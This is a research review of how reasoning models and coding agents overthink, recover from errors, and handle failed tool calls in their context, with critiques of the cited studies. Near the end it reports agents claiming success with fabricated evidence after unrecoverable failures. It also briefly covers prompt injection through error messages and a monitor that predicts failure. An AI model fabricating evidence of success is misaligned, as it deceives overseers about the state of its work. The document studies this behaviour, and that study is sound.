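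These harm rates don't necessarily contradict Kang and colleagues' finding that reasoning models rarely change an answer after writing it down, because the forced-answer method counts passing guesses along with real reversals. If a model would have answered 42 when interrupted and later settles on 45, the forced-answer method records harm, while Kang and colleagues would record no change because the model had not yet chosen to give 42 as its answer.

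Cutting the reasoning short does not reliably help. In the tests with images, Caldarella and colleagues stopped models once the forced answer had stayed the same for five lines. This halved the length of the reasoning but lowered accuracy from 66.5 to 64.3 percent. They also report that the harm rate rose from 10.1 to 18.4 percent, but these figures don't fit the paper's definition of the harm rate. Under that definition, accuracy plus the harm rate should equal the share of questions on which the model was ever right. Shortening the reasoning cannot increase that share, yet the reported figures add up to 76.6 percent for the full reasoning and 82.7 percent for the shortened reasoning.

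Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, count only answers that the model states. If these are $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_K$ and the correct answer is $a^*$, a response shows "answer drift" when

$$\hat{a}_i = a^* \text{ for some } i < K, \quad \text{but} \quad \hat{a}_K \neq a^*$$

The printed definition reverses the two conditions, but the text and examples make the meaning clear. Nemotron-Nano-4B, a small reasoning model from Nvidia, drifted in about 20 percent of its responses to AIME-level problems. In both of the paper's worked examples, the model found the right answer several times but kept checking it until it reached the token limit. Some results are therefore wrong because the model fails to stop, even though it never settles on a different answer.

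### Doubt as a cause or a symptom

Lee and colleagues also counted phrases that might signal overthinking. Phrases announcing a new approach, particularly "alternatively", were 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in wrong responses as in right ones. Hedges such as "wait" and "hmm" appeared at about the same rate in both, roughly once every 200 words.

The fourfold difference is in the number of changes of approach per response, and wrong responses are longer. Among responses of similar length, the wrong ones still changed approach more often, so length doesn't explain the whole difference. Problem difficulty still might explain it, because a model has good reason to try something else when a problem is hard. Comparing right and wrong responses to the same problem would control for difficulty, and the researchers collected enough responses to do this, 32 per problem.

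Experiments that add or remove switching words, such as "wait", give better evidence of their effects. Penalising these words raised accuracy a little, so some switches cause errors. But when Tsui added "Wait" after a planted error, models corrected it more often. Kou and colleagues also found that OLMo-3 wrote "wait" far more often after an error than after a correct step. These results suggest that most expressions of doubt come from difficulty, and that removing them all would also remove useful corrections.

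Lee and colleagues therefore train the model on whether its reconsideration leads to a right answer, rather than on its wording. Their method, DASH, splits each response at every stated answer, reinforces the stretches that lead to a right answer, and penalises those that lead to a wrong one. The penalty grows as the stretch goes on. When a response finds the right answer but ends on a wrong one, ordinary GRPO would also penalise the reasoning that found the right answer.

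The evidence for DASH is mixed. The main comparison is with a version of GRPO that removes the bias towards long wrong responses. In one set of results, DASH scores slightly higher on AIME 2025 (50.8 against 50.3 percent) but lower on average across four tests (67.2 against 68.4). In another, with one of the four tests replaced, DASH scores higher on average (59.4 against 58.1) but lower on AIME 2025 (47.5 against 50.3).

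### When another check helps

Suppose a model has the right interim answer with probability $p$. Another round of checking makes it lose a right answer with probability $a$ and repair a wrong one with probability $b$. It follows from Zhang's formula for revised answers that checking helps only if the repairs outnumber the losses, $(1-p)b > pa$, which is the same as

$$p < \frac{b}{a+b}$$

The numbers in this table are invented:

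| Task | $p$ | $a$ | $b$ | Repaired | Lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 2% | 20% | 1.0 points | 1.9 points | −0.9 points |
| Hard | 40% | 5% | 15% | 9.0 points | 2.0 points | +7.0 points |
| Hard, and the model lacks the knowledge | 40% | 5% | 2% | 1.2 points | 2.0 points | −0.8 points |

On the easy task, the model corrects a fifth of its wrong answers and spoils only one in fifty of its right ones, but checking still does more harm than good because so few of its answers are wrong. Difficulty alone does not determine whether checking helps, as the third row shows, because a model that can't recognise its mistakes gains nothing from looking for them.

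If $a$ and $b$ stay the same, repeated checks move accuracy towards $b/(a+b)$, whatever the starting accuracy. On the hard task in the second row, accuracy rises from 40 to 47 percent after one check and to about 64 percent after five, and it always stays below 75 percent. The later gains will probably be smaller than these figures suggest, because the model fixes its easiest mistakes first. A reliable outside test brings $a$ close to zero, because there is no reason to abandon an answer that has passed.

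The best amount of checking depends on the task, so a fair benchmark needs both easy and hard questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) combines a score for easy questions, $x$, with a score for hard ones, $y$, as $2xy/(x+y)$, which is low if either score is low. Claude Sonnet 4 without extended thinking scored 97.4 on the easy questions and 32.1 on the hard ones, for a combined score of 48.3.

### Agents that think instead of acting

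In Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), *The Danger of Overthinking*, the word "overthinking" has a different meaning. It describes an agent that relies on its own predictions when it should consult the environment. The researchers ran 19 models on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each run from 0 to 10, without telling it whether the repair had worked. An agent gets a high score if it:

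- keeps planning and does little,
- sends several actions at once after a setback, without waiting for the results, or
- ends the task without checking with the environment.

The score doesn't measure whether an agent reconsiders too much. Under the scoring instructions, an agent that applies the same failed fix three times gets a 0, because it waits for a result each time. An agent that wrongly declares success without running a test gets a 10, although many people would say it thought too little.

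This helps explain why o1, surprisingly, overthought more at low reasoning effort than at high effort. The paper reports a 35 percent difference, but the average scores, 2.77 and 2.43, differ by only 14 percent. Cuadron and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that more reasoning limits overthinking. With less reasoning, o1 may have finished early or sent several actions at once more often. OpenAI also keeps o1's reasoning private, so the judge saw only its visible text and actions, and longer reasoning could not raise the score directly.

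High effort also solved more problems than low effort, 29.1 percent compared with 21.0 percent, but cost 1,400 dollars instead of 400. Running o1 twice at low effort and keeping the run with the lower overthinking score solved 27.3 percent for 800 dollars, so the score helps identify bad runs. Changing the interface had a larger effect. With its built-in format for tool calls, o1 at high effort solved 47.7 percent, and its average overthinking score fell to 1.05. Some of what looked like overthinking may therefore have been trouble with the original format.

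Predicting results instead of observing them has a cost that grows with the number of steps. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, had models solve puzzles by keeping track of a sequence of exact changes. In their model of GPT-4o, the chance of a mistake at step $d$ is $0.02 + 0.001d$, so the chance of completing $m$ steps without one is at most

$$\exp\left(-0.02m - 0.0005\,m(m+1)\right)$$

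This gives 77 percent for 10 steps and 34 percent for 30, close to the measured 78 and 34 percent. The close match is expected because the researchers fitted the model to these results. Across twelve language models, accuracy was 17 to 42 percent with written reasoning alone and 76 to 94 percent with tools. An agent that runs a program after each change avoids most of this build-up of errors.

Newer tests suggest that extra reasoning alone doesn't make agents better at deciding whether to act. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that did not exist. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code unchanged in 61.5 percent of cases at low reasoning effort and 65.8 percent at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt helped more, much as giving agents permission to stop did in ToolMaze.

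Reasoning can also lead an agent to skip a useful action. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes one agent that did a calculation incorrectly in its reasoning instead of calling the code tool it needed, and another that decided an online document was inaccessible before trying to open it. The same agents succeeded on such tasks with thinking turned off, but these are selected examples and don't show how often this happens. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) found both too much and too little reasoning in one agent. Runs with too much used more tokens and tool calls without a matching gain in performance, while those with too little tended to end in wrong or incomplete solutions.

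### Searching too little or checking too much

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim et al., 2026) judges an agent's persistence from its actions alone. The agent moves around a grid in which some cells contain tasks, and some tasks become available only after it has completed others. Entering a new cell counts as exploration, and returning to a known task that is ready counts as exploitation.

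A move is an error if it takes the agent no closer to any useful destination. Where there are several destinations, an agent could wander between them forever while always getting closer to one, so the researchers also track its path since it last made progress:

$$S = c + e + n$$

Here $c$ is the number of closed loops in the path, $e$ is the number of crossings of any passage after the first two, and $n$ is the number of visits to any cell after the first two. A move that raises $S$ is an error. An agent can go down a corridor and come back without penalty, but starting down it again is an error. This separates ordinary backtracking from dithering, which a simple count of reversals would not do.

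The study covers 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two completed every task. Exploration error, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success between models, while exploitation error accounted for only 0.6 percent. The design of the task explains much of this contrast. An agent that doesn't explore can't find the goal, and it makes few exploitation errors because it has found little to exploit. The result could be quite different in a task that gives all the information at the start.

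Other experiments also show agents settling too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose 50 times between two helpers, one better than the other. They usually picked one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B searched for the highest point of a hidden function. It often found a minor peak and spent most of its remaining attempts nearby.

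Agents can also check too much. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed budget of noisy measurements to spend on testing new candidates or retesting promising ones. Three models spent most of the budget on retests. On an artificial set of candidates, another model relied on single measurements, and all five made worse final choices than a simple scripted strategy. The models that retested too much had run short of new candidates worth trying. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced their retesting, and two of them then made much better choices on real protein data.

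## Keeping or removing failed attempts from the context

After an attempt fails, most harnesses add the failed call and the error message to the context and continue. They could instead delete the attempt, summarize it, or keep it and add a note. Engineers and researchers disagree about which works best, partly because they have studied different kinds of error in very different models.

### The case for keeping failures

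In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) draws on building Manus, an agent that makes about 50 tool calls in a typical task, to argue for leaving failed attempts in the context. Ji objects that cleaning up the record after an error, or resetting the model and trying again, as developers often want to do, removes evidence. When a failed action and its error message stay in the context, Ji says, the model becomes less likely to choose similar actions. Ji counts keeping them there among the most effective ways to improve an agent.

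An agent might guess the address of a web page and get a "page not found" error. If the harness deletes the guess and the error, the context is the same as it was before the guess, so the agent's most likely guess is probably still the same address.

Keeping the record intact also saves money. Providers can reuse earlier computation for unchanged text at the start of the context. When Ji wrote the post, a million input tokens for Claude Sonnet cost $0.30 if the provider could reuse its computation and $3 if it could not. Editing an early step means paying the full price for everything after it, so Manus only adds to the end of its context. It does drop bulky material that the agent can fetch again, such as the text of a web page whose address it keeps.

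Ji draws on experience with a widely used product rather than measurements, and says that none of the post's lessons is a universal truth. Schmid (2025), in a separate post also titled *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, reports that Manus later revised its harness to deal with "context rot", the loss of performance as a context grows.

### The case for removing them

Language models learn to predict how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes may be most likely to continue with another mistake. Ji's post also describes a version of this problem. When Manus reviews a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeats similar actions because the context is full of them. Manus therefore slightly varies the wording and format of its records to break the pattern.

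A failed attempt can also keep the false belief that caused it in the context, as in the run where an agent waited 81 turns for a reply from the wrong colleague. Some experiments support removing failed attempts. Letta's agents did worst when they received the full record of another model's failed run, and Llama 3.1 8B fixed more programs when Adnan and Kuhn cleared the conversation partway through.

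### Self-conditioning

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's past errors cause new ones, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words. On each turn the model receives one word, adds its number to a running total and reports the new total.

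Almost all the models got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would do so in 86 percent of runs. The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

The fall could result from the growing length of the context alone. To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share were wrong. They measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if it updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

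Both explanations were partly right. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, but larger models lost less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in the largest models, so greater size did not prevent self-conditioning.

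Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning trains models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or because the harness removes the model's reasoning from earlier turns. The models' reasoning also did not refer back to their earlier answers. They could ignore those answers because the dictionary and all the words were still in the prompt. An agent halfway through editing a program cannot ignore its earlier work in the same way.

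The experiment also did not test the failures Ji is mainly concerned with, which produce an error message. The history contained wrong answers with no indication that they were wrong. Wrong answers that look like accepted ones may well be bad examples even if clearly marked failures are useful evidence.

To see whether the effect occurs in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 percent on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks in text) resembled self-conditioning. This is weak evidence that self-conditioning caused those failures, because the researchers looked for runs in which an agent kept repeating its mistakes, and an agent will also do that if the task is too hard for it.

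### Sliding windows and reminders

The simplest way to limit a model's exposure to old errors is a sliding window, in which the harness keeps only the most recent turns. In the running-total task, Gemma3 12B did better as the window became shorter. A short window suits this task unusually well because the model needs only the dictionary, the last total and the new word. In other tasks, an agent with a short window could forget which files it had changed or which payment it had already made.

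Asking the model to check its earlier work was less successful. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total on each turn and recalculate if necessary. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning improved at first, but the checks soon filled their context and their accuracy collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

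A shorter window cannot help if the most recent turn contains the error. In Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, numbered a series of records and made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed the number in one of the model's earlier lines to 10 more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and never corrected it.

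When the harness instead stated the true count before every later record, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. A second experiment made the task harder by putting irrelevant text before each record:

| Added to the irrelevant text | Runs with a counting error, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 |
| Neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 |
| The correct count, at every step | 0 |

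A single reminder was much less reliable. In 15 runs, Serval gave one only after the first error. The count then stayed correct in four runs, went wrong again in five and never recovered in another five. The remaining run ended too soon to tell.

These results suggest that a harness should restate important facts often instead of relying on the model's own record. But Serval's reminder came from a program that always had the correct count, and few harnesses have such a source for every important fact. Reminders can also do harm. When Serval repeated the task's rules before every record, the model soon made an error in spotting duplicate records in all eight runs on the main test machine, and the count went wrong in six of them.

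### A model of contaminated retries

Retrying a whole task raises the same question on a larger scale. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes a simple model in which a failed attempt stays in the context and makes every later attempt worse. Each attempt has $T$ steps, and all of them must succeed. The chance of an error at each step is $\varepsilon_0$ on the first attempt and a higher value, $\varepsilon_1$, on every later one. The chances of success are therefore

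$$p_0 = (1-\varepsilon_0)^T \quad\text{and}\quad p_1 = (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$$

To fail $K$ times in a row, the agent has to fail once with a clean context and $K-1$ times with a contaminated one. Its chance of succeeding within $K$ attempts is

$$P_K = 1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

Yang applies this to results for Verdent, a commercial coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified. Verdent solved 76.1 percent of the problems on the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three (pass@3). If all three attempts had the same independent chance of success, the agent should have solved

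$$1-(1-0.761)^3 \approx 98.6\%$$

$p_1$ has to be only 11.3 percent to match the actual figure. Yang assumes eight steps per attempt, which gives error rates of 3.4 percent per step on the first attempt and 23.9 percent on later ones, 7.1 times as high.

The ratio depends on the assumed number of steps. It would be 3.7 with one step and would approach 8 with very many. Yang reports that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001, but this fit doesn't test whether the model is right, because Yang chose its only free parameter, $p_1$, to match one result.

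Differences in difficulty between problems could produce exactly the same results without any contamination. Suppose an agent always solves 69.3 percent of the problems, has an even chance on another 13.6 percent each time it tries, and never solves the remaining 17.1 percent. If every attempt starts with a clean context, it solves

$$69.3 + 13.6 \times 0.5 = 76.1\%$$

on the first attempt and

$$69.3 + 13.6 \times (1-0.5^3) = 81.2\%$$

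within three. The formula for independent attempts predicts far more because it gives every problem the same 76.1 percent chance.

Yang's own comparison supports this explanation. Two other agents made five separate attempts at each problem, each with a fresh context:

| Agent | First attempt | Within five attempts | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| USEagent | 33.2% | 49.5% | 86.7% |
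| OpenHands | 26.8% | 44.1% | 79.0% |

The shortfalls here are 37 and 35 points, about twice Verdent's 17, although no failed attempt was in the context. Yang attributes these shortfalls to problem difficulty but Verdent's to contamination, arguing that Verdent's three attempts were consecutive and shared a context. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* defines pass@3 as the share of problems solved within up to three attempts, which would fit attempts made in separate contexts equally well.

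The paper also concludes that clearing the context before a retry always helps. This follows directly from the assumption that $\varepsilon_1$ is greater than $\varepsilon_0$, so it isn't evidence for that assumption. The formula for the best number of steps per attempt contains a sign error. The proof treats the maximum of its failure function as the minimum. To measure contamination, researchers would have to retry the same failed problems with and without the earlier attempt in the context.

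### Copying a failed call

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, makes that kind of comparison for single tool calls. Let $C$ be the context before a call, $a$ the text of a call that will fail, and $o$ the resulting error message. If $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a text, the corrective gain is

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o)$$

The gain is positive if seeing the call fail made the model less likely to write it again, and negative if more likely.

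Adding the record does two things at once. It puts the words of the call into the context, where the model can copy them, and it tells the model that the call failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, $n$, which did not say how the call had gone:

$$\text{copying} = \log \pi(a \mid C, a, n) - \log \pi(a \mid C)$$

$$\text{meaning} = \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, n)$$

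The two effects add up to $-G$. If the model understands the error message and acts on it, the second should be strongly negative.

Gumaan tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than those in most current agents. In a simulated office with 12 tools, the gain was negative for all six. On average, each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely as before. When the models had to choose among the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The increase varied widely between models, with the probability reaching 0.88 in the smallest and 0.25 in Llama-3.2-1B.

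Copying accounted for 83 percent of the effect. The meaning of the error message had little influence, and in the office tasks it slightly increased repetition, perhaps because the message included the tool's name and inputs again. In a second test, in which three of the models repaired short Python programs, the error messages discouraged repetition a little, but copying had a much stronger effect.

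Gumaan then changed how the harness recorded the failure. Neither the length of the error message nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a clear difference. Quoting the failed call in the error message made repetition more likely. Describing the failure without quoting the call removed 76 percent of the effect. Such a description might say that an attempt to create a calendar event failed because one input had the wrong format. A bare note that the first attempt had failed worked just as well, so the benefit came from removing the call itself.

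Gumaan let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 tasks with up to six steps each. The table shows the share of failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failed action.

| What the harness did after a failure | Exact repeats | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 31% | 10 |
| Kept both, with an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 14 |
| Described the failure without the call | 16% | 8 |
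| Deleted the attempt | 80% | 8 |
| Kept both and blocked the exact call | 8% | 10 |

Deleting the attempt led to the most repetition, which fits Ji's argument. The model always chose its most probable next token, so it made the same choice again when the harness restored the earlier context. With some randomness in the output, it might have tried something else. Such randomness may be why clearing the conversation helped in other experiments, though those also cleared much more than a single step.

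Less repetition did not come with more success. In one task the model sent the same faulty command to save a file five times in a row. When the harness blocked that exact command, the model kept it but added pieces of the error message as an extra input, which also failed. With the instruction not to repeat, the model solved four more tasks, but repetition did not clearly change. The differences in success are hard to interpret because there were only 24 tasks and one very small model.

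### The same failure in five forms

Woo and colleagues tested larger models and more ways to present a failure. They compared 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 60 invented scenarios. In each scenario the same tool call failed in three ways, so that the right response was to repeat the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user. The harness then presented the failure in one of five forms:

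| Form | Failed call and its result | What the harness added |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | Nothing |
| C1 | Kept | Advice at the end of the tool's result |
| C2 | Removed | A note with advice, normally at the end of the user's earlier message |
| C3 | Kept | The same note in a new user message after the failure |
| C4 | Removed | The same note in a new user message |

The note restated the call, its inputs and the error message. The advice was one sentence on what to do next, for example that the same call would probably succeed if repeated. C2 and C4 therefore removed the original record but kept almost all of its information. The comparison is mainly about the form of the record, since all five forms keep information about the failure in the context.

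The choice between C2 and C3 made little difference for most models. The exceptions were two Llama models, which often failed to stop when the original exchange was missing. When the right response was to stop, Llama-3.3-70B did so in 95 percent of cases with the unchanged record (C0), 2 percent with C2, which removed the exchange, and 100 percent with C3. Llama-3.1-8B stopped in 98 percent of cases with C3 and never with C2 or C4.

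In further tests with the failed exchange removed, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the tool in all 60 cases, even when the harness told it not to call any tool again. It stopped in 59 cases when the history contained one failed exchange followed by a new user message. Without the new message, it stopped in 58 cases if the history contained three of its failed attempts. Repeated failures made this model more likely to give up, whereas they made Gumaan's smaller models more likely to repeat the failed attempt again.

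Averaged over all models and kinds of error, C3 led to the right next action more often than C2, by 3.9 points among the smaller models and 5.3 points among the larger ones. The difference disappears without the two Llama models. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, did slightly better with C2.

The researchers also inserted failures into recordings of real coding sessions, with 90 cases for each of two Qwen models. Qwen3.6-27B chose the right action in 57.8 percent of cases when the harness kept the failed exchange and 45.6 percent when it removed it. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the figures were 55.6 and 51.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Under a stricter scoring rule, the difference for Qwen3.6-27B could also be due to chance, and all the cases came from six sessions. The results mildly support keeping the failed exchange in long tasks, where it may contain details that the agent needs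 later.

Woo and colleagues replaced C0 with C3 and raised the success rate on ToolMaze's loud failures by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Both forms keep the failed exchange, so the gains came from the added note, and the comparison doesn't test whether to keep or remove the attempt. In the smaller models, nearly all of the gain came from temporary faults, where the success rate rose from 2.7 to 28.3 percent. For permanent faults, it rose only from 48.3 to 51.0 percent.

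The study gives little support to Ji's point about cost, at least in the short run. In the real coding sessions, the model had to process a median of 1,081 tokens from scratch with C3 and 965 with C2. Changing the latest step requires little reprocessing because everything before it stays intact. If an early step is changed much later, the provider has to reprocess all the text that follows it.

### What model size may change

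Woo and colleagues also calculated Gumaan's corrective gain for most of their models. It averaged 0.45 per token for the smaller group and 0.52 for the larger one. In these models, the record of a failure usually made the failed call less likely, but it made the call more likely in about 12 percent of cases.

This fits Gumaan's finding that, within a model family, the harmful effect was weaker in the larger model. A line fitted to Gumaan's six models would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warned against relying on it. The positive average for models with 3 to 35 billion parameters suggests that the change happens at a much smaller size. But the two studies used different tasks, so they can't show at what size the change happens or that size alone causes it.

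A positive gain is also not always good. Gumaan's failed calls were all wrong, so the model should have avoided them. After a temporary fault, however, the model should repeat the call, and most of the models in Woo and colleagues' first experiment repeated it too rarely. A very small model may need help to stop repeating a bad call, while a somewhat larger one may need to be told that its call was correct.

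Larger models still seem vulnerable to unmarked errors. Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning in models far larger than any that Woo and colleagues tested. Larger models may use an error message as evidence but treat their own unmarked mistakes as examples to follow. However, the experiments also differ in other ways, including the number of errors in the history. A direct test would put the same wrong answers in the context with and without a message that marks them as wrong.

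### A procedure for choosing

A harness developer can start by separating the agent's actions from its mistaken beliefs. The context should keep a record of any action that may have changed a file, an account or an outside service, because a failed attempt may still have taken effect. It should normally also keep the reason for the failure, because that rules out some of the next actions.

False beliefs need to be corrected, not just deleted. If the harness can check a fact, such as which files have changed or which tests pass, it should state the current answer near the end of the context and update it as the work continues. Serval's results suggest that one correction may not be enough. The harness can remove long outputs if the agent can retrieve them. A summary should distinguish what the harness has checked from what the agent has concluded.

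Suppose an agent tries to install version 9 of a charting library and the installer reports that no such version exists. The harness could replace the long installation log with this note: "Installing the charting library failed because the requested version does not exist. The project's files are unchanged." It should include the second sentence only if it has checked the files for changes. The note omits the original command. This omission may help a very small model, but a larger one may do better with the command included, since it shows exactly what to correct.

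The developer should first compare the unchanged record, a description without the failed call, and the unchanged record followed by a note. The developer can save the agent's state just after each of a few dozen real failures and continue from it with each version. The sample should include failures after which the agent ought to repeat the call, correct it or stop, since a version that helps with one kind can harm another, as it did in the Llama models. If the model's output is partly random, the developer should run each version several times per failure. The developer should also measure whether the agent finishes the task, because Gumaan's methods reduced repetition without improving success.

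Model size suggests where to begin:

| Model | Evidence so far | First form to try |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 2 billion parameters | Failed calls encouraged repetition in all six models | Describe the failure without quoting the call |
| 3 to 70 billion parameters | Failed calls usually discouraged repetition, but some models stopped properly only with the original exchange | Keep the exchange and add a note with advice |
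| Larger models without reasoning | Unmarked errors lowered accuracy | Keep marked failures and correct wrong facts |
| Reasoning models | Unmarked errors had no effect on Qwen3 in one simple task | Keep the record and test whether removing it helps |

The results in the last two rows come from a single running-total task, and none of these studies compared keeping with removing on the leading closed models. Llama and Qwen models in the same size range responded differently, so a developer should repeat the test after changing models.

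Adding a note also creates a security risk. An error message from an outside website or service may contain instructions meant to mislead the agent. If the harness copies the error into a user message, as C3 does, the model may give those instructions more authority than it would if they appeared in a tool's result. A harness that handles untrusted content should write the note without quoting the error and leave the original message in the tool's result.

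## Telling recoverable errors from fatal ones

An agent usually recovers from mistyping a command, but not from deleting the only copy of a file. Many errors fall between these two, and researchers use three tests to decide whether an error was fatal.

| Test | The error was fatal if | What the test can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | The agent never recovered from it in the recorded run | What happened in that run | Whether recovery was possible |
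| Correction | Replacing that step with a correct one would have saved the run | Which step to repair, if someone makes the change and runs the agent again | Whether the agent could have recovered without help |
| Resampling | The agent often succeeds when it continues from just before the step, but rarely from just after it | How much the step lowered this agent's chances | Why they fell, and whether another agent could recover |

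### Lock-in in command-line runs

*Failure as a Process* is a large hindsight study. Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,794 runs on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, each in three harnesses. In every failed run, the annotators looked for three steps:

- the decisive error, which determines the failure and need not be the first error in the run
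- lock-in, the step after which no correct recovery appears
- the first observable sign that something is wrong, if there is one.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing Git repository, a folder in which the program Git tracks changes. The decisive error came at step 2, when the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it with `cd`. The command printed nothing and left the agent in the wrong folder, but the agent assumed it had worked. At step 6 the agent tried to set up a Git branch and began building the site in the wrong folder, which the annotators marked as lock-in. The first observable sign of the error came at step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

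The run may still have been recoverable at step 7, despite lock-in at step 6. Even at step 23, the agent could probably have found the repository and moved the finished pages into it. Zhao and colleagues accept this, and call such errors only "empirically unrecoverable". The first sign of the error may also have come before step 23, because Git normally prints an error when asked to create a branch outside a repository, but the published record shows no output for the step where the agent tried this.

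Across the failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12 and the median first sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median window between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step, even though the medians for those two events are about five steps apart. This can happen when a few runs have long windows. For example, if three hypothetical runs have decisive errors at steps 2, 7 and 13 and lock-in at steps 12, 8 and 14, the medians are 7 and 12, but the windows are 10, 1 and 1 steps, so the median window is one step.

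The window measures how soon agents stopped making useful corrections. It was absent in 39.1 percent of failed runs and lasted more than ten steps in 239 runs, about a fifth. A better agent in the same situation might have had much more time, because the window doesn't measure how long a correction remained possible.

### Errors and warnings in successful runs

The agent recovered from at least one error in 71 percent of the successful runs, so an error alone is a weak predictor of how a run will end. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

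Error signals appeared about as often in successful runs (74 percent) as in failed ones (72 percent), but agents acted on at least one signal in 92 percent of successful runs and 37 percent of failed ones. The last two percentages presumably cover only runs that had a signal, since only 74 percent of all successful runs had one.

Part of the gap arises because Zhao and colleagues count only responses made before recovery became impossible. In a failed run, that often limits the count to the first dozen steps, before most signals appear. A successful run never reaches that point, so all of its steps count. A fairer comparison would measure whether the agent in each run acted on the first signal within a fixed number of steps.

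### What causes decisive errors

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacking the necessary knowledge | 24.0% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Carrying out a reasonable plan incorrectly | 8.8% |
| An obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misreading output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
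| Acting before a basic check | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

Zhao and colleagues group five of these causes as "epistemic", meaning that the agent had the information it needed, or could have obtained it, but did not use it properly. Together they accounted for 57.9 percent of decisive errors. The share ranged from 44 to 80 percent across the 21 combinations of model and harness.

In one such run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at a particular location. It got an error because `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder somewhere else. But its second command was written to create the folder and then run `sudo` only if that worked. The only error was again that `sudo` was missing, so creating the folder must have worked.

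Hindsight may have led the annotators to label some gaps in knowledge as unverified assumptions, although they agreed well on the causes (kappa 0.83).

### After lock-in

Zhao and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by what the agent mostly did after lock-in. "Wasted steps" are all the steps after lock-in.

| What the agent did | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
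|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Kept repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents used the most resources when they tried to repair the wrong problem. They detected that something was wrong but misdiagnosed the cause, and kept trying plausible repairs.

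Fabrication was more common than it appears from the last row, because agents often combined it with other behaviour. It appeared in 26 percent of failed runs, and 84 percent of it began at or after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to unrecoverable failure, not a cause of it. The timing is weak evidence for this, because annotators decide where lock-in falls by looking for when an agent stops correcting its error, and an agent that starts inventing results has usually stopped doing so.

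### A monitor that warned too late

To see whether software could catch failures in progress, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of a run and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. They tested 2,659 openings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

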